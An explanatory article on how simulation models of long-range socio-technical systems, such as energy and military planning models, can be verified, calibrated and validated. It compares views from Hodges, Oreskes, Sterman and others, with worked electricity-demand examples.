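# Scenario analysis with models that cannot be validated against the future

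## Forecasts, scenarios and what it means to validate a model

Scenario analysis is the study of several possible courses of events, each following from stated assumptions, to help with decisions whose effects last for years or decades. Governments, armies and companies often work out these courses with computer models of socio-technical systems, such as an energy system or an army, in which people, institutions and technology affect one another. A company that builds a power line today wants some idea of the demand for electricity in forty years. A model can estimate that demand, but nobody can check the estimate yet because there are no data from that year.

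In the early 1990s, two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the US military, argued that unvalidated models can still be useful. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, distinguished models that experiments can validate from those behind most policy studies, which experiments cannot validate. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, judged that the central models of combat analysis were almost entirely unvalidated and that most would stay so. Explaining what such models can be useful for requires a few terms that different fields use in different ways.

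### Models, parameters and structure

A simulation model represents some part of the world as a set of equations or rules, usually run on a computer, that turns inputs into a course of events. The inputs are starting conditions, constants and, in policy work, the decisions under study. *On the Scenario Approach to Simulation Modeling for Complex Policy Assessment* (Clapham, Pestel and Arnaszus, 1979) uses farm policy as its example. Analysts translate government instruments, such as taxes, quotas and tariffs, into numbers that the program accepts, and the program calculates how the farm system responds. It outputs a set of quantities over time, and people then decide which policy is best.

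*Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Military Simulations* (Davis, 1992) uses a falling object to distinguish the "bare model" from its data. The bare model is the equation for the object's height, Y(t) = Y(0) − ½gt². The data are the strength of gravity, g = 32 feet per second squared, and a starting height of 10,000 feet. With these data, the equation predicts that the object will reach the ground after 25 seconds.

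The two numbers are parameters, or inputs to the model, and the form of the equation is its structure. Doubt about a parameter is fairly easy to deal with. If g might be 32.2, an analyst can run the model again with that value. Doubt about structure is harder to deal with. Davis's equation leaves out air resistance, so a football dropped from 10,000 feet would take much longer to land than the 25 seconds the equation gives. An analyst could lower g until the landing time was right, but the equation would then put the ball too high early in its fall.

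In models of societies, it is often unclear which equation is right. Davis counts the choice between exponential and straight-line growth as a question of structure. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) calls the gap between a model and the real system "model discrepancy" or structural error. The council warns that this gap is sometimes the largest source of uncertainty in a prediction and is hard to estimate without relevant observations.

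### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification means checking that the program does what its builders intended. Davis describes a designer who wants a force ratio to cover only the troops on the front line, but the programmer's code also counts the reserves behind them. Verification should catch this error. A large model can only be verified to a degree, because nobody can run every combination of inputs. A program can also pass every such check when the theory of battle behind it is wrong.

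Calibration means choosing parameter values so that the model's output matches observations. The National Research Council calls this an "inverse problem" because the analyst works back from the results to the inputs, usually by minimizing the differences between observed and calculated values. A close fit after calibration is weak evidence that the model is right, because the analyst chose the values to produce the fit. For example, a model of a football's flight can match the observed landing time even though its value for g is too low.

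Validation means showing that a model represents reality well enough for its purpose. The National Research Council's definition, taken from a 1998 aerospace guide to simulating fluid flow, includes the words "from the perspective of the intended uses". The same model may therefore be good enough for one job and useless for another. Davis adds a second element, how much confidence the assessment deserves, by which he means roughly how much a person would bet on the model's predictions given all the remaining doubts.

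Validating a model meant to predict means testing its predictions against data. Models with other purposes need other tests, so Davis distinguishes between predictive, descriptive and structural validity. A model has predictive validity if it can predict the features of interest to a known accuracy, over a known range of conditions and time. It has descriptive validity if it can explain events after they have happened, and structural validity if it contains the right objects and processes. A model can have some of these kinds of validity without the others. A statistical rule that derives next week's weather from today's weather and the month may predict tolerably but explain nothing. A good model of a military campaign may contain the right forces and explain a past war well, yet fail to predict the next one, because its results depend on how well the enemy fights and on decisions that commanders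 have yet to make.

Modellers who cannot test a model against the future often use a hindcast, in which they run the model over a past period and compare the result with what happened. Davis cites 1984 work by Bonder that examined whether the combat model Vector-2 could reproduce the battle for the Golan Heights in the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours. Davis treats this as a test of description. Such a test can use facts that became known only afterwards, such as the orders each side gave, which an analyst would not have before a war. A hindcast is also much weaker evidence if the modellers calibrated the model on the same period.

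Some writers object to the vocabulary itself. Oreskes (1994) argues in *Verification Validation and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that verifying a statement means establishing that it is true, which nobody can do outside a closed system. In the paper's example, a person says "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the person is not at home. The person meant what they said, but something the statement did not account for interfered. On this view, even a long run of successful predictions does not prove a model true. The usual definition of validation sets a lower standard than truth, and modellers in some fields can meet it.

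### Weather forecasting, where validation works

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physical model of the atmosphere. The centre combines new observations with the previous forecast to estimate the atmosphere's present state, then calculates how that state will change. A few days later, it scores the forecast against the observed weather. Meteorologists call this scoring "verification", but in the terms used above it is validation.

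One of the centre's measures uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, with roughly half the atmosphere's mass below it. Staff correlate the predicted departures from normal height with the observed ones, and record how many days ahead the forecasts extend before the correlation drops below 80 per cent. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) shows this record back to 1981.

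Some periods are easier to predict than others, so the centre also scores a "persistence" forecast, which assumes that the weather stays as it is. In the most recent year, the average error of the six-day forecast was the lowest on record in both hemispheres. Haiden and colleagues point out that the weather in the southern hemisphere had also become slightly more persistent, which probably helped. In the northern hemisphere, the error of the persistence forecast had increased, so easier weather cannot account for the improvement there.

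The modellers use the same scores to judge whether a change to the model was an improvement. In November 2024 the centre introduced a new version, which treats the model's uncertainty differently and makes more use of temperature readings from ground stations. For forecasts of winter temperatures near the ground in the northern hemisphere, the main error score improved by 11 per cent one day ahead and 2 per cent ten days ahead. The comparison with real weather also exposed a fault. ECMWF runs its model many times from slightly different starting states, and some of the new runs were rather extreme, so the centre expects to reduce the spread between runs in a later version.

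These tests do not depend on agreement about structure. In 2025 ECMWF put into service a machine-learning model, which learns patterns from past weather data, alongside its physics-based model. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the new model's errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller. It locates tropical cyclones more accurately but tends to make them too weak. Validity depends on use in the sense that a forecaster may prefer the new model for deciding which stretch of coast to evacuate and the old one for predicting wind speed.

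The evidence for forecast skill also gets weaker as forecasts reach further ahead, and good scores at six days are no evidence of skill for next summer. Haiden and Chevallier find that skill is still rising for second-week forecasts, but that the rise for the third and fourth weeks is only marginally significant. They call the skill of the seasonal forecasts for 2025 modest. The National Research Council calls the use of a model outside the conditions in which it has been validated "extrapolative prediction".

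Weather forecasters can validate their models partly because the atmosphere keeps obeying the same physical laws and partly because they can test their forecasts often. A centre that issues a six-day forecast every day can compare about 365 forecasts a year with the weather that followed. *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (Bigelow and Davis, 2003) describes validation as relatively straightforward when a model rests on settled theory and reliable data. It adds that military planners often have to work with models or data of very uncertain validity. A planner looking forty years ahead at a changing society is in an even worse position.

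### A small model of electricity demand

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose that people find a new use for electricity, and that a planner must decide how much capacity to build for it. Demand today is 1, in whatever unit is convenient. The planner's analysts assume that it grows along an S-shaped curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

Here x(t) is demand after t years, r is the growth rate and K is the ceiling, the level at which everybody who wants the new use has it. Demand grows at a proportional rate of r(1 − x/K), where 1 − x/K is the unfilled share of the ceiling. Growth is therefore almost exponential at first and slows as demand nears K.

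The structure is the S-shaped curve, and the parameters are r and K. Part of the verification takes a minute with pencil and paper: at t = 0 the formula must give 1, and for very large t it must approach K. It does both. For calibration, the analysts could fit r to the first few years of meter readings, though readings that early would hold little information about K. Suppose that their best estimates are r = 0.10 and K = 20. After 40 years, e^(−rt) is e^(−4), or about 0.0183. Nineteen times that is 0.348, and 20 divided by 1.348 is 14.8. The whole run looks like this:

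| Year | Demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 10.3 |
| 40 | 14.8 |

Demand initially grows at 9.5 per cent a year. It passes half the ceiling shortly before year 30, and by year 40 growth has slowed to about 2.6 per cent.

### Forecast, projection or scenario

The figure of 14.8 can express quite different claims. One is a point forecast, a single predicted value for a future quantity, which here means that demand in year 40 will be 14.8. Anyone who offers the figure as a point forecast vouches for the equation and both parameters.

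As a conditional projection, it means that demand in year 40 will be 14.8 if the growth rate r is 0.10, the ceiling K is 20 and the curve has the right shape. If demand turned out to be 6, the forecast would be wrong, but the projection might still be right, because growth might have been slower than 0.10. To test the projection, we would have to put the actual growth rate and ceiling into the equation and see whether it gave 6. *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, makes the same distinction. It says that projections differ from predictions because they depend on assumptions, for example about future technology, that may or may not come true.

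A scenario is one possible course of events that follows from stated assumptions, with no claim that it will happen. The IPCC asks that the assumptions be coherent and consistent with one another, and stresses that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". In the example, the scenario is the whole course of events in which the new use spreads quickly for three decades and then begins to run out of new customers. The number for year 40 is one detail of it. Clapham and colleagues use the word in nearly this sense when they treat each run of a policy model as a scenario, since it represents one set of assumptions.

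In practice, people come to treat conditional projections as forecasts. The World Bank's guide to climate terms says that a projection becomes a prediction when someone calls it "most likely". Labelling the demand run a "best estimate" encourages the same confusion. Davis describes how critics complained that analysts had overestimated losses in the 1991 war against Iraq by a factor of ten. He replies that many of those analysts had presented their figures as upper bounds and had warned that losses could be far lower if Iraqi troops proved ineffective, so the critics had mistaken a conditional statement for a forecast.

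A planner who wants a forecast might ask the analysts how likely each value of r and K is, and sometimes they have no good answer. Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of the outcomes. The IPCC takes its version of this definition from Lempert and colleagues, who published it in 2003. For the new use of electricity, engineers may disagree about whether use will reach a ceiling and how likely fast growth is, and the power company and its customers may disagree about whether a shortage is worse than an idle power station. These disagreements remain after a run with r = 0.10 and K = 20. A power line ordered this year will still be standing in year 40, but nobody can test the model that far ahead, which leaves open what the planner can learn from its result of 14.8.

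## Whether long-range social models can be validated

Researchers disagree about whether any test available today could validate a model like the planner's. Some hold that nobody can validate a model of a changing society for prediction so far ahead. Others reply that prediction is the wrong standard, and that modellers can test such a model well enough for its purpose.

### Four conditions for a validatable model

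Hodges and a RAND colleague, James Dewar, set out a demanding standard in *Is It You or Your Model Talking?* (1992). Their conditions concern the situation that a model describes, so better programming cannot make up for a situation that fails them. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, a review of long-term energy forecasts for the United States, restate the conditions:

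1. People can observe the situation.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. It also stays constant "across variations in conditions not specified in the model".
4. People can collect ample and accurate data about it.

A model is validatable, meaning it could yield predictions that deserve high confidence, if the situation it describes meets all four, and any other model is non-validatable. A non-validatable model may still serve one of the six legitimate uses that Hodges found, but its predictions are likely to be imprecise, and nobody can quantify their errors.

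Models of satellite orbits can be validated because observers can track a satellite, the laws of motion do not change from year to year, and the influences that the equations leave out are small. Satellite navigation depends on their precision. Even a model that can be validated may not predict everything exactly, because chaos and quantum mechanics limit some predictions, but physicists can work out how severe those limits are.

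Demand in the forty-year electricity model is fairly easy to observe, because meters record consumption. The ceiling K can't be observed until growth slows. Craig and colleagues add that nobody measures some important features of an energy economy, and that companies keep data on other features private.

The need for constancy over time is a much bigger obstacle. In the S-shaped curve, growth slows only because fewer people are left to take up the new use, and this would have to stay true for forty years. Craig and colleagues argue that nothing in an economy stays fixed except the laws of physics. People invent technologies and reorganise their institutions, and a single event can change relationships that a model treats as permanent. The main example in their review is the oil embargoes of the 1970s. Forecasters had not foreseen how far the American economy could respond by using energy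 more efficiently.

The demand equation also leaves out wars, taxes and rival technologies. An analyst can safely omit them only if they stay the same or don't affect demand. A law against the new use would change the demand curve, but the equation has no term for such a law. The analyst could add one, but would need to know in advance which of the many omitted factors would matter.

A forty-year forecast yields one result after forty years, while a weather centre gets one every day. Public electricity supply began in the 1880s, so even a complete record covers only three separate forty-year periods. Figures from other countries would add cases, but these would not be independent, because an oil crisis affects most countries at once.

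Craig and colleagues conclude that long-range energy models fail both conditions on constancy. They do not list a shortage of data as another failure, and it does seem less basic. More years of records would eventually fix the shortage if the economy's structure stayed constant, but if the structure changes, a longer record mostly describes the economy as it was before the change.

### People who react to the prediction

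Hofmann (2015) argues in *Reasoning Beyond Predictive Validity* that modellers can seldom validate social simulations by prediction. One reason is that people can read a forecast and deliberately act against it. Hofmann also mentions inventions with unforeseeable effects and the difficulty of knowing a society's present state well enough to start the model correctly.

Suppose the planner publishes the run in which demand reaches 14.8, and the power company can supply only 10. Customers might then buy more efficient equipment, and the company might raise its prices. If demand levels off at 9 as a result, the figure of 14.8 is 64 per cent too high, yet the model may have correctly described what would have happened if nobody had acted. Craig and colleagues observe that such a failure can be a sign of success, because predicting a problem can lead people to avoid it, and that much climate modelling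 is done for this purpose.

A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. If the company builds enough capacity for 14.8, cheap and plentiful electricity may encourage the demand that the model predicted. In both cases the outcome is a poor test of the model, because the analyst does not know what demand would have been without the forecast.

### What a good fit can prove

Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz reached a similar conclusion about models of groundwater and rock chemistry. Forecasts do not change how groundwater behaves, so their argument does not depend on human behaviour. It builds on their point that proof requires a closed system, one whose components are independently established and known to be correct.

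Pure mathematics can meet that standard, but a model of water moving through rock cannot. The modeller needs to know how easily water passes through every part of the rock, but has measurements for only some parts. Those measurements are usually made at a much smaller scale than the blocks of rock in the model, which may be metres or kilometres across. The measurements also rest on assumptions, for example about how an instrument behaves.

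Philosophers call these additional assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. If the output disagrees with the observations, the modeller knows that something is wrong but may be unable to tell whether the main theory or an auxiliary hypothesis is at fault. Usually the modeller keeps adjusting the model until the output fits. Oreskes considers agreement a worse dilemma, because a different model might have produced the same output. Scientists call this non-uniqueness.

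Anyone who concludes that a model is right because its predictions came true commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone might plan to stay at home if it rains, for example. A visitor who finds them at home revising a paper might conclude that it is raining, but they may have stayed in on a sunny day because they decided the paper was important. Similarly, a model with 10 per cent annual growth implies that demand will double in about seven years, but if demand does double, some other process may have caused it.

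Errors can also cancel. A demand model might overestimate the number of users by 25 per cent and underestimate each user's consumption by 20 per cent. Its total would be exactly right, because 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. Once everybody had become a user, only the second error would remain, and the total would be 20 per cent too low.

Modellers often try to guard against such accidents by calibrating the model on one part of their data and comparing its output with the other part. Oreskes objects that the output usually fits the second part poorly and that the modellers then adjust the model again, so they end up using the second part for calibration too. Oreskes calls the result "forced empirical adequacy".

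Later checks on groundwater models support the worry. Oreskes cites a review of five studies in which researchers checked a model's predictions after some years. None of the models had predicted accurately. In several cases the modellers had calibrated the model on records too short to cover the range of natural conditions. Five cases are too few to establish how often models fail, but they show that in practice a model can fit past data well and still predict poorly.

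Oreskes accepts that successful predictions confirm a model to some degree, especially when they are numerous and varied, but a model can also fail outright.

### Two growth curves with the same past

A calculation with the demand model shows that a good fit may provide little evidence about the distant future. Suppose demand starts at 1 with an initial growth rate of r = 0.10. One analyst assumes that growth continues without limit, which gives x(t) = e^(0.10t). Another uses the S-shaped curve with the same r and a ceiling of K = 100.

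| Year | No limit | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.67 |
| 15 | 4.48 | 4.33 |
| 20 | 7.39 | 6.95 |
| 40 | 54.6 | 35.5 |
| 60 | 403 | 80 |

After 15 years the two figures differ by about 3.5 per cent, which errors in the readings or one unusually cold winter could hide. After 60 years one is five times the other. Dividing the first formula by the second gives the ratio between them:

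1 + (e^(rt) − 1) / K

While demand is small compared with the ceiling, the fraction is close to zero and the curves nearly coincide. But the fraction grows exponentially, so the curves eventually move far apart. Oreskes likewise notes that small errors that do not affect the fit over the historical record can produce large deviations over much longer periods.

Calibration makes the two models even harder to tell apart. If the first analyst lowers the growth rate from 0.10 to 0.0977, the unlimited curve reaches 4.33 in year 15, the same value as the other model, and stays within 1 per cent of that model throughout the fifteen years. In year 60 the unlimited curve still gives about 352.

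### Testing a model for its purpose

Defenders of long-range models question the standard these arguments apply. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) cites Caswell's 1976 comparison of models to tools such as hammers and screwdrivers, which people make for particular tasks. On this view, it makes little sense to call a model valid without naming its task.

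Researchers in system dynamics have developed this position in detail. The method, which Jay Forrester created at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, represents a company or an economy as a set of feedback loops and calculates how it behaves over time. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, attributes three principles to the field: no test of validity is absolute, none is objective and none is enough by itself. Forrester wrote that validity, "divorced from purpose, has no useful meaning".

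The most surprising of these claims is that there are no objective tests. Sterman illustrates it with the t-test, which economists use to judge whether a parameter differs from zero. The test assumes that the equation has the right form and that the measurements are perfect. If either assumption is false, the result may be poor even though the relationship the economist is looking for exists. Interpreting the result therefore requires someone to judge whether the assumptions hold.

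Whether either growth curve is good enough depends on what it is used for. Suppose the planner only has to decide whether a power line with a capacity of 10 will be full within 25 years. Demand reaches 10 after 23 years on the unlimited curve and after 24 years on the curve with a ceiling, so either model would do. But the planner could not rely on either one to decide how much land to reserve for the lines needed in year 60.

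System dynamicists can also test models without data from the future. Sterman sorts these tests into tests of a model's structure, parameters, behaviour and policy recommendations. One structural test checks that the units are consistent. In the demand model, r is a rate per year and t is a number of years, so their product has no units, as required for an exponent.

Another test feeds in extreme values to see whether the response still makes sense. If demand started at 120, above the ceiling of 100, the growth rate r(1 − x/K) would be −2 per cent and demand would fall back towards the ceiling, which is reasonable. The unlimited curve does badly, because after 200 years it puts demand at about 485 million times today's level. The modeller therefore has good grounds for preferring a ceiling, although fifteen years of meter readings did not provide any. The test does not show how high the ceiling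 is. With a ceiling of 1,000, demand would be 4.47 after 15 years and 288 after 60.

Sterman recommends estimating parameters from evidence "below the level of aggregation", such as interviews, surveys and engineering data. An analyst would then estimate the ceiling from the number of households that could adopt the new use and the electricity each would need, rather than by fitting a curve to total demand. This also leaves the record of total demand available as an independent test.

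Sterman calls fit to historical data a weak but necessary test. System dynamicists care more about whether a model reproduces the pattern of events than whether it matches each year's value. This is because random disturbances accumulate in social systems. Sterman reports Forrester's result that even someone with a perfect model could not predict individual values further ahead than a quarter of the system's natural period, which would be two years for an economy with an eight-year business cycle.

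Sterman therefore proposes dividing the error by its source. If S stands for the simulated values and A for the actual ones, the mean of the squared errors has three parts:

(mean of S − mean of A)² + (s_S − s_A)² + 2(1 − ρ)s_S s_A

Here s_S and s_A are the standard deviations of the two series, which measure how widely each varies, and ρ is the correlation between them. The first part is bias, a constant gap between model and reality. The second appears when the model's swings or trend are too large or too small. The third measures how badly the model mistimes individual ups and downs.

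Suppose the simulated values average 10 and the actual values 9, both standard deviations are 4, and the correlation is 0.95. The three parts are 1, 0 and 1.6, so bias accounts for 38 per cent of the total and mismatched timing for the other 62 per cent. If the model deliberately leaves out the business cycle to study long-run growth, the mismatched timing may not matter. The bias should be explained whatever the model's purpose, although its cause may be a harmless simplification.

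Modellers can also test the parts of a model separately. An energy modeller, for example, can check the losses in a cable or the efficiency of a boiler. Hofmann's example is combat simulations, which can use tested figures for elementary processes such as movement. A vehicle's maximum speed over rough ground may then be enough to show that a proposed manoeuvre is impossible. But Hofmann warns that validating these processes never guarantees a valid prediction for the battle as a whole.

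David Lane (2015), in *Validity is a Matter of Confidence*, traces a similar change outside system dynamics, in operational research, which uses mathematical methods to help organisations make decisions. An influential 1967 paper by Naylor and Finger focused on whether models predicted well. A year later Fishman and Kiviat argued that a model of a hypothetical system could not be validated at all. By 1971 Van Horn was describing validation as building "an acceptable level of confidence", and in 1983 Gass described this confidence as a judgement that users make with a purpose in mind, not a property of the model itself.

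A standard based on confidence has a weakness, since people can be confident and wrong. Oreskes warns that a model may confirm its users' biases, and Hofmann concedes that expert judgement has a long history of fatal errors. Passing the tests of units, extreme values and parameters is much stronger evidence for a model than a client's satisfaction, because a model can fail these tests whatever its users believe.

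### Rejecting models instead of confirming them

Modellers may still learn something by trying to prove a model wrong, even if nobody can prove it right. In *On (in)validating environmental models* (2022), Keith Beven and Stuart Lane, who study rivers and floods, propose replacing validation with "invalidation". Modellers in their field have long records but imperfect knowledge of rainfall, soil and flow.

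In their approach, modellers decide before looking at the output how far it may differ from the observations. These "limits of acceptability" allow for errors in the observations, because nobody should expect a model to be more accurate than the data. The modellers then run the model with many sets of parameters, discard every version that falls outside the limits and keep all the others. They report how much the remaining versions disagree as part of the result. If no version survives, they have to look for a better model or better data.

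This procedure can reject some versions of the demand model. Suppose the reading for year 15 is 4.4 and the analyst accepts anything within 5 per cent of it. The unlimited curve and the curve with a ceiling of 100 both pass. A curve with a ceiling of 20 and r = 0.10 gives 3.8, so the analyst rejects it. But raising r to 0.112 brings that curve up to 4.4, and it then gives just under 20 in year 60. The accepted curves now range from about 20 to 403 in that year. Beven and Lane caution against confusing the rejection of a set of parameters, as in this example, with the rejection of a model's structure.

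Real models fail such tests. Researchers have used SWAT, a program that simulates soil and water, in hundreds of river catchments. Beven and Lane cite a 2018 application in which it could not reproduce both the flow and the phosphorus of one catchment accurately enough, even after calibration and with allowance for errors in the data. They note that modellers can be reluctant to conclude that a model has failed. In a comparison of 21 models on a large catchment in northern Scandinavia, the results varied greatly, but the researchers rejected only one model, whose water budget was out of balance by more than 3 millimetres a year.

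Setting the limits requires judgement. An analyst might tolerate failure on 5 per cent of the observations, as in an ordinary statistical test, but in a study of flood risk those observations may be the highest peaks. Faulty data can also lead the analyst to reject a good model. Beven and Lane therefore ask modellers to agree on the criteria with the people affected and to record their decisions. They also accept that a model that passes every test against past data may fail under different future conditions.

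### How modellers validate in practice

Eker, Rovenskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Practice and perspectives in the validation of resource management models*, asked modellers which of these views they held. The researchers circulated a short online questionnaire for two months by email and social media through their professional networks. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers analysed 164 of the 188 responses, because the other respondents had skipped the questions about validation.

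Some 79 per cent of respondents agreed that usefulness was the most important criterion of validity, and 67 per cent said the same of representing reality, which means many agreed with both. Model builders tended to favour usefulness, but people who only used models were mostly neutral or disagreed. Eker and colleagues found this surprising, because one might expect users to care most about whether a model serves its purpose.

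Among respondents, 41 per cent considered a model's ability to reproduce the past strong evidence that its projections would be accurate, while 33 per cent disagreed. About a third accepted the argument, by then decades old, that validity could not depend on reproducing the past because several models can do so, and another third rejected it. Sixty-two per cent thought that decision-makers find a model credible if it reproduces historical data, and 65 per cent thought that they do if its assumptions and uncertainties are clearly explained.

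The questionnaire also asked about models that generate many scenarios without predicting which will occur. Of the respondents, 39 per cent saw no need for a different kind of validation, while 32 per cent wanted one. Most (79 per cent) rejected the idea that a scenario model's output matters more for validation than its structure.

Eker and colleagues compared these answers with published research. They collected 10,739 publications on model validation, 748 of which also dealt with scenarios, and used a program to group the abstracts by words that tend to occur together. "Data" was prominent in every group from the full collection. Among the scenario publications, "uncertainty" was not one of the fifty most frequent words in the group on methods.

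The survey drew its respondents from the researchers' own contacts, so it is better evidence that modellers disagree than of how many hold each view. Most respondents were scientists, so the answers about decision-makers are second-hand. The word counts show what researchers write about in abstracts, which may differ from the tests they perform. Both sources still suggest a habit of relying on historical data, even in work on scenarios.

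### Where the disagreement lies

The two camps agree more than their argument over the word "validation" might suggest. Sterman and Oreskes both deny that a close fit to the past proves a model right, but think a bad fit can count against it. System dynamicists don't need to claim that anyone has measured the error of a forty-year prediction.

Hodges and Dewar differ from system dynamicists over what a user may do with a model that has passed the available tests. Hodges and Dewar reserve the word "validatable" for models whose predictions could warrant high confidence. System dynamicists will rely on a model if there is good reason to trust it for a particular purpose, such as comparing two policies. Their approach is reasonable if the purpose does not require an accurate figure for the distant future.

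Comparing policies may still require a forecast. Suppose that a small power line is cheaper if demand in year 60 is 80, and a large one is cheaper if it is 403. The planner cannot rank the two lines without deciding between the growth curves that produce these figures. If one line is better on every curve that has survived testing, the planner has a much stronger case for building it, although the right curve may be one that nobody has tried.

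A successful hindcast gives the planner grounds to prefer the model to rivals that failed the same test. It is stronger evidence if the period lay outside the calibration data and included an upheaval, such as an oil crisis, that a wrong model would probably have missed. It can also support a short extrapolation into similar conditions. For example, the two growth curves still differ by only 6 per cent five years after the end of the fifteen-year record.

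Even when a hindcast succeeds, its error cannot be taken as the margin of error for a much later date. If the ceiling were really 100, the unlimited curve would be off by less than 4 per cent in each of the first fifteen years, but too high by about 400 per cent in year 60.

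## Hodges on the legitimate uses of a bad model

A model that cannot be tested against year 40 or year 60 may still be useful to a planner. Hodges tried to list the uses of such a model and explain the logic of each. He starts from the problem that policy analysts often have data on a system's inputs but none on its outputs. They could calculate the outputs with a tested model, but many have only what he calls a bad model.

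### What makes a model bad

Hodges calls a model bad if it seems realistic enough to its user but some data contradict it, part of it is grossly implausible, or it is conjectural, meaning that data neither support nor contradict it. He applies the term to the model as a whole, so a model with sound parts can still be bad. He says he meant the term to be polemical. The forty-year demand model is conjectural, and therefore bad, because fifteen years of meter readings fit several curves about equally well.

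Davis and Blumenthal (1991), who also had ties to RAND, warned in *The Base of Sand Problem* that the US Department of Defense was coming to depend on combat models while paying far too little attention to their substance. They thought the word "validation" might suggest too much certainty and preferred "evaluation". Hodges keeps "validation" for models that predict and uses "evaluation" for other models.

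He distinguishes four degrees of uncertainty that a modeller can face:

1. There is no empirical evidence at all, a situation for which his word is theology.
2. There is some evidence, but the modeller can say little that is specific without assuming a precision that the evidence does not support. Combat modelling is his example.
3. The relationships are sound, but the parameter values are in doubt.
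4. Both the relationships and the parameter values are sound.

Hodges writes about the first two. In his experience, the parameters are rarely the only thing in doubt, although he mentions formulas that relate an aircraft's design and fuel capacity to its range as an exception. He had never seen a policy analysis in which both the relationships and the values were sound. He adds that many modellers write as if only their parameters were uncertain, when a little questioning would show that their problem is harder.

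A bad model can still play a legitimate part in an argument if the path from premises to conclusion is clear and correct. Hodges finds six such uses and discusses them roughly in order of how subtle and how easily abused they are.

### Bookkeeping and automatic management

The simplest use is bookkeeping. RAND had developed a set of programs called DRIVE to schedule repairs at US Air Force depots and distribute the repaired parts. DRIVE also displayed where the broken and usable parts were throughout the Air Force's supply system. Hodges argues that these displays would help managers even if they ignored the schedules. Evaluating a model used this way requires only verification, which means checking that it reads the right numbers and summarises them correctly.

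A model can also give people a reason to keep better records. DRIVE's data were poor, but as base commanders and maintenance officers became interested in the program, they became interested in the data too. Other people then found unrelated uses for the improved records. The test of this use is whether the data are more accurate after the model's introduction than before.

One of Hodges' colleagues, who worked with models of nuclear exchanges, wanted to classify their outputs as bookkeeping too, because such models do little more than count weapons. Hodges disagrees because turning the inputs into outputs requires claims about nuclear war, most of which have no empirical support. The demand model can likewise be used to organize meter readings, but its figure of 14.8 for year 40 is not a record of any measurement.

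A bad model may also be part of a system that acts more or less automatically. Road engineers use Kalman filters, a statistical method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings, to process data from sensors in the road and control how many cars enter a motorway. They have little reason to believe the filter describes traffic realistically, but they can easily judge how well it performs. Another such system, DRIVE, schedules repairs with a model of part failures, and decades of data contradict every element of that model. Yet early results from a prototype at the Ogden Air Logistics Center suggested that DRIVE scheduled repairs as intended. Hodges considers it irrelevant that the failure model is false, as long as somebody can independently judge how well the whole system performs.

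That judgement has to be made under conditions close to actual use. Failures simulated by DRIVE's own model would be the easiest possible test, because they would fit the system's assumptions. The requirement nearly rules out this use for long-range planning, because the owner of a power line has to wait decades to learn whether the line was the right size, while a traffic engineer can watch the cars and adjust the filter.

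### Arguments from a boundary

An a fortiori argument draws a conclusion about the real world from a model that everybody knows to be false. Hodges divides it into three steps, in which X is the situation that the model describes and A is a policy:

1. If X were true, A would be the best policy.
2. X is a boundary on the actual situation.
3. The ways in which reality differs from X favour A.

His main example is spare parts supply. The standard Air Force models assumed that failures were more predictable than decades of research had shown them to be. RAND researchers were proposing a supply system that would respond quickly to failures instead of relying on accurate predictions. If the responsive system is better even when failures are fairly predictable, it should be better still when they are less predictable. Hodges and Pyles (1990), in *Onward Through the Fog*, had already argued that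 analysts biased their results by omitting crucial sources of uncertainty and neglecting systems' ability to respond to the unexpected.

In a made-up example, two air bases share ten spare parts. A rigid system sends five parts to each base at the start of the month, while a responsive system keeps all ten at a depot and sends them out as aircraft break down. In the model, six aircraft break down at one base and four at the other, so the rigid system leaves one aircraft without a part and the responsive system leaves none. In reality the numbers might be eight and two, and the rigid system would leave three aircraft without parts. The model understates the responsive system's advantage, so correcting the error strengthens the conclusion that the responsive system is better. If the model had favored the rigid system, perhaps because it was cheaper to run, the analyst could not conclude which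 system was better, since less predictable failures might reverse the result.

Each step needs a different kind of support. The claim that X would make A the best policy concerns only the model. The analyst has to derive it correctly but has no reason to check whether X is true, having already assumed that it is false. The claim that X is a boundary needs evidence from the world, here the records showing that real failures vary more than the model's do.

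The claim that reality differs from the model in ways that favour A is also a claim about the world. Hodges supports it with the common-sense argument that only a responsive system can adapt when failures are erratic. He finds this kind of support acceptable, "although not squeaky clean". His caution seems justified, because common sense can miss a difference that favours the other system. A responsive system depends heavily on transport between the depot and the bases, and an enemy can attack that transport. If the model leaves out such attacks, reality differs from it in two ways that favour different systems, and the argument no longer shows which system is better.

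Hodges' other example comes from a colleague who studied new types of weapons for the Army. In the combat simulation JANUS, a new weapon works exactly as advertised. Real combat is harsher, so a weapon that does badly in JANUS should do badly in war. The colleague liked JANUS because it "limits the bullshit" of people promoting new technologies. This argument can justify rejecting a weapon but not buying one, because success under JANUS's easier conditions doesn't show that the weapon would succeed in war.

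The planner could argue in the same way. Suppose a small power line can carry 10 units and a large one is worth its extra cost only if demand passes 10 within 20 years. The unlimited curve with a growth rate of 0.10 puts demand at 7.4 in year 20. If real growth can only be slower than this, the small line is enough, and it does not matter that nothing can grow without limit. But the planner needs evidence from outside the model that growth cannot be faster. At a rate of 0.12, demand would reach 11.0 in year 20, and the large line would be the better choice.

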